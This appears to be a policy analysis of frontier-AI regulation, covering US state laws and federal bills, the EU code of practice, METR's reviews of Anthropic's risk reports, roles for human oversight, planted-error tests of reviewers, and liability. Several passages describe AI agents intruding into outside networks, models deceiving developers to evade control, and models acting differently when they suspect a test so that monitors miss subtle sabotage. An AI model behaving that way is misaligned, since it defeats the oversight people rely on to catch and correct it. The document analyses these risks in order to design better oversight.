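In Europe, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that sign the code can rely on it to show compliance, while those that don't, such as Meta, must show compliance another way. Signatories write a framework and a report on each model, often bring in outside evaluators, and decide in advance how much risk they will accept.

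The table separates requirements for documents and processes from requirements that a model or safeguard perform well enough in tests before the developer may proceed. It includes three bills before Congress.

| Law or bill | Documents and processes | Tested result |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | None set by the state |
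| New York RAISE Act | Framework, incident reports within 72 hours | None set by the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework, yearly independent audit from 2028 | None set by the state |
| EU code of practice | Framework, model reports, evaluations, incident reports within 2 to 15 days | The developer must meet risk limits that it sets itself |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | No binding federal standard |
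| MONITOR Act (bill) | Evaluation by independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act (bill) | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, before internal or external use |

The state laws in force or about to take effect mostly require developers to write a plan and follow it. This resembles management-based regulation and has the same weakness if nobody judges the plan. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law by departing from its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little.

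Nathan Calvin, an advocate of AI safety laws, has accused Anthropic of being the first company to write a separate "frontier compliance framework" that is weaker than its main safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to the summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Both could be right, because a company that cannot predict next year's models has good reason to avoid rigid promises, but its legally enforceable document then commits it to less than its voluntary one.

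The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by the main duties. The publicity will matter more than the fine to a company with billions at stake in a product launch.

European penalties are larger. Developers of general-purpose models face the same maximum fines as deployers, and in August 2026 the Commission gained the power to impose them. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that about three weeks later the Commission sent several companies questions about their safety practices. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has nevertheless criticised the Commission's enforcement and said that companies are not doing enough to avoid losing control of their models.

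According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), SB 813, signed in 2026, makes California the first state to certify independent organisations that verify AI companies' safety claims. An early version of the bill would also have given developers some protection in injury lawsuits if such an organisation had certified their model. The value of this verification depends on the claims being checked, because an inspector can confirm that a company followed its review procedure without learning whether the procedure catches anything.

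### What the bills in Congress would add

The three federal bills would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has changed on this last point since July, when its sponsors wanted federal rules to take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank.

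Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the only one that would have government staff test models directly, and it would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". These powers could in effect stop a company from fully automating its AI research. Most of the bill would take 18 months to take effect, but the government would have emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately.

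Without waiting for Congress, the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. If auditors have not agreed on a common test by then, developers will have something like a certificate from a firm they pay. Coglianese and Lazer warned that this arrangement could make inspectors lenient.

### What METR learned with access

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is much more serious than a vendor's FactSheet. It makes numbered claims, explains the company's monitoring and lists reasons its argument might be wrong. It concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the models the company used in July was low.

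Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, but had no wider access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Because of the withheld examples, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

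An outsider who read only the public report would therefore have reached the right conclusion about July's models but trusted the monitoring too much. That mistake could become dangerous as the models improve, because the company could no longer rely on their capabilities being weak. A law that required Anthropic to publish a risk report, but let no outsider read the full version, would not have exposed the mistake.

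METR had found simpler problems before. Anthropic's February report used a survey of its own staff to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, and that the survey was too small and too coarse to prove much. METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic then planned to revise the public version, but METR did not report any change to the models or their use.

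Access had a more practical effect in August, when preparing transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, led Anthropic to find a gap in its own first search for hacking incidents. Its staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, even though the models in them had been able to reach the internet. The set contained a fourth intrusion, from January.

Anthropic has since given METR wider access but also redacted more. According to Akinai Kanehiro (2026), on the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would get nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over their risk analysis. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the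 redactions protected information that could help other companies build AI faster, which is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing. The public now gets a better-informed judgement than in October but can check less of the evidence behind it.

### Triggers and the burden of proof

Lawmakers can be exact about which companies a rule covers and leave open how those companies must make their systems safe. SB 53 partly does this. It uses a computing threshold and a revenue figure to define which developers are covered, and has them write their own frameworks. New York's experience with its hiring law supports being exact about coverage, and Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews support leaving the duties open, at least where a regulator is active.

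An exact computing threshold can become a bad measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold may in time be more dangerous than an older one above it. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold. But triggers based on capability bring back the ambiguity that an exact number avoids. Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for models that speed up AI research, and the company revised the threshold's definition in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that July's models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. A law could use computing and revenue to decide who is covered, then have someone outside the company judge whether a model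 has crossed a capability threshold.

Lawmakers also have to choose who must prove that oversight works. Colorado presumes that an AI score influenced a decision if the employer looked at the score. A frontier AI law could similarly presume that a developer does not control its internal agents until the developer provides evidence that it does. This would give developers a reason to collect evidence before an accident.

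A developer may be unable to prove what such a law requires. A recruiter can record a judgement before seeing the score, but nobody has a reliable test for hidden misalignment in a highly capable model. A regulator that insisted on proof would have to block every advanced model. Accepting a long argument instead would encourage developers to get better at writing such arguments. A narrower presumption would avoid some of these problems. For example, the law could presume that an agent had unsupervised access to a sensitive system unless the developer showed who could stop it, how quickly, and when they had last practised doing so.

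### What the human is there to do

The SAFE AI Act's phrase "meaningful human oversight" does not specify what the person is supposed to achieve. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue that lawmakers often put a person into an automated process without deciding this. They call the mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers reading such a list assume that a person and a machine together will have the strengths of both, but the combination creates its own problems, such as automation bias.

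Crootof and colleagues name nine roles a human might have. A person who does one well may be useless at another, and each role needs different evidence. The table covers six of the roles and adds a way an inspector might check each at a frontier developer.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Notice and fix errors, bias or a poor fit with the situation | Plant errors and count how many the person catches |
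| Resilience | Take over or stop the system in an emergency | Run an unannounced shutdown drill and time it |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make a decision legitimate | Compare the reasons with the evidence the person saw |
| Dignitary | Make sure that a human being deals with the person affected | Ask the people affected how they were treated |
| Accountability | Bear responsibility for the outcome | Check that the person had the power to prevent it |
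| Friction | Slow a fast process down | Measure the delay and what staff did with it |

The retail chain's recruiter might be there to correct the ranking, to reassure applicants that a person had considered them, or to take the blame. If the law requires a human but doesn't specify the role, the chain can choose the cheapest one. At a frontier developer, an engineer who approves thousands of an agent's actions a day can hardly correct them all, but might still be able to stop the agent. A rule that gave the engineer the job of stopping the agent would lead the company to build a good stop button and practise using it.

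Lawmakers who specify the human's role may choose one that people soon cannot perform. A statute that required engineers to correct every error in an agent's code would have made some sense when agents wrote a few lines at a time. If agents worked for days, the same statute would make those engineers overseers in name only. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the whole system of people and machines, using lessons from railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. A regulator would then consider whether there is a reviewer, but also the design of the alarm, the length of the shift and the reviewer's freedom to stop the work.

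### A test with planted errors

The corrective role is the easiest to turn into a performance rule. Suppose a law requires reviewers to catch at least 80% of serious errors. An inspector takes 200 of an AI agent's proposed changes to a company's software, hides a serious error in 20 of them, and sends all 200 to the usual reviewers. The reviewers catch six of the 20 errors, or 30%, so they fall short of the requirement.

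The reviewers caught 6 of the 20 errors, a detection rate of 30%. Because 20 errors is a small sample, the inspector also calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 such tests. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a range of roughly 15% to 52%. The whole range is below 80%, so the company clearly fails. Reviewers with a true detection rate of 80% would do this badly in only about one in 500,000 tests.

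A pass would be harder to interpret. Reviewers who caught 16 of the 20 errors would score 80%, but the interval would run from about 58% to 92%. Lawmakers could require the whole interval to lie above 80%. Reviewers would then have to catch all 20 errors, and those who catch 90% of errors on average would do so only 12% of the time. With 100 planted errors, they could miss up to 12 and still pass.

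The inspector also has to look at the other 180 changes, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches all 20 errors but makes the agent useless. If the reviewers wrongly rejected nine of the 180, their false-alarm rate would be 5%, and the rule could also limit that rate. Somebody would first have to check those 180 changes carefully, since the agent may have made real errors that nobody planted.

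A company could game such a test in several ways:

- It could choose errors that are easy to see, such as a deleted password check.
- It could warn the reviewers, give them extra time that day or send its best people.
- It could repeat the test and report only the best result. Reviewers with a true rate of 65% would catch at least 16 of 20 errors about 12% of the time, but with five attempts they would have a 47% chance of doing so at least once.
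- It could let planted errors become recognisable, so that reviewers learn what a test looks like and relax on other days.

An outside inspector could prevent much of this by writing the errors, mixing them into ordinary work over several months and counting every attempt. The planted errors would still appear more often than real ones, and reviewers who find an error in every tenth change will stay more alert than those who might see one a year. The inspector could plant errors less often, but would then need longer to collect enough cases.

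AI monitors can take the same test, and a company could plant thousands of errors for them because running them costs little. A bigger problem may be that the monitored model behaves differently when it suspects a test. In a March review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) warned that alignment test results may mean less in such cases, and Anthropic's August report lists underestimating models' awareness of being tested among its limitations. A pass therefore shows the regulator only that a monitor catches the kinds of errors the inspector planted. The monitor may still miss subtler sabotage by a model that can detect when it is not being tested.

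### Safe harbours for tested performance

A law could reward companies that pass such tests with protection from some liability. In the worked example of the retail chain, real testing became the cheapest option once a court could tell it from paperwork, and a published detection rate would help a court do that. Basing this safe harbour on performance would also avoid the uncritical deference that Krieger and colleagues found among judges.

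*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) gives good reason to doubt that frontier AI is ready for laws that tie legal protection to safety tests. Cotra, an AI risk researcher, argues that companies do not yet make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. It is hard to tell whether companies' training has made their models safer or only better at the published tests. If lawmakers tied legal protection to one of those tests today, they could protect a company because it had trained its model to pass.

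A safe harbour also removes the reason to be safer than it requires. A developer that passed a test of its code reviewers would gain nothing in court by looking for dangers elsewhere. Lawmakers could limit the damage by covering only the kind of harm that the test measures, ending the protection after a few months or whenever the model changes, and refusing it to a company that knew of a danger the test missed. They could also treat a pass as evidence of care that an injured person may rebut. Each limit makes the protection less attractive. A hiring tool that does the same job for years could probably still qualify under all of them, but a frontier model that its developer updates every few weeks probably could not.

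### Inspection and incident reports

Inspection has the best support in the earlier evidence, from French privacy regulation and the state audit of New York City's hiring law. There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could inspect them all.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot fill this role. METR is small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. Gyges compares it with a financial auditor, who would have to step aside over such ties. METR discloses these ties, and it has published criticism that Anthropic presumably did not want. But a company's permission is a weak basis for inspecting it. A reviewer with a legal right of access could ask questions that one who depends on that permission might hesitate to ask.

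Government inspectors would have that right but might lack the staff. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on a proposal to require an assessment before release, points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It suggests that with about five laboratories to cover, direct government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. If the agency fell behind, it would have to delay models or approve them without examining them properly, and political pressure would favour approval.

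Incident reports cost less and could help solve the problem of rare harm, because a regulator that learns of a hundred near misses can look for patterns without waiting for a catastrophe. But the state laws define incidents too narrowly for this. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of these laws with an earlier federal draft, reports that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade control. An agent's entry into another company's network may therefore not have to be reported if it hurts no one and destroys nothing. Mills reports that a California executive order of September 2026 asked state agencies for new safety plans, which will probably extend reporting to "loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hacking cases.

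A wider duty to report would still depend on developers noticing their own incidents. Anthropic discovered its fourth intrusion about seven months after it happened. If reports lead to fines and headlines, developers have a reason to search less thoroughly, and the developer with the best monitoring will seem to have the worst record. Lawmakers could punish late reporting or concealment more severely than the incidents themselves. A regulator could also run its own searches on samples of a company's transcripts, as state auditors in New York did with employers, and compare what it finds with what the company reported.

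### Liability that contracts cannot shift

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable to outsiders for their models' unintended actions. Liability caps in a developer's contracts would not limit these claims, but the developer could still try to pass the cost to the customer who was using the agent. A rule like Colorado's limits on indemnities in discrimination cases could prevent this.

Liability works badly for the largest harms because no company can pay more than it has. Suppose an accident would cause $1 trillion of harm and the developer could pay at most $100 billion before going bankrupt. A precaution that cuts the yearly chance of the accident from 1% to 0.5% is worth $5 billion a year to society, but saves the developer only $500 million a year in expected damages. If the precaution costs $2 billion a year, a developer that considers only its own costs will not take it, even if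 the courts would certainly find the developer liable. Insurance could increase the amount available to pay damages, but insurers have little experience to help them price such a policy.

The wording of a liability rule would also matter. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the blueprint it reviewed states liability for severe harm as a single principle, without the standard a court would need. A negligence rule would require judges to settle questions that specialists still dispute, such as how much testing is enough, while strict liability would not. But strict liability could fall on a small company that modified an openly available model and could never pay. The original developer, which has more money and more influence over the model's behaviour, could argue that the modification caused the harm.

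Lawmakers could collect some of the money earlier by charging developers for each near miss, such as when an agent enters an outside system but damages nothing. Developers would owe the charges while they could still pay them, and those taking more risk would owe more. This would work only if someone other than the developer could find the near misses, because a company that pays for every incident it reports has good reason not to read its transcripts.
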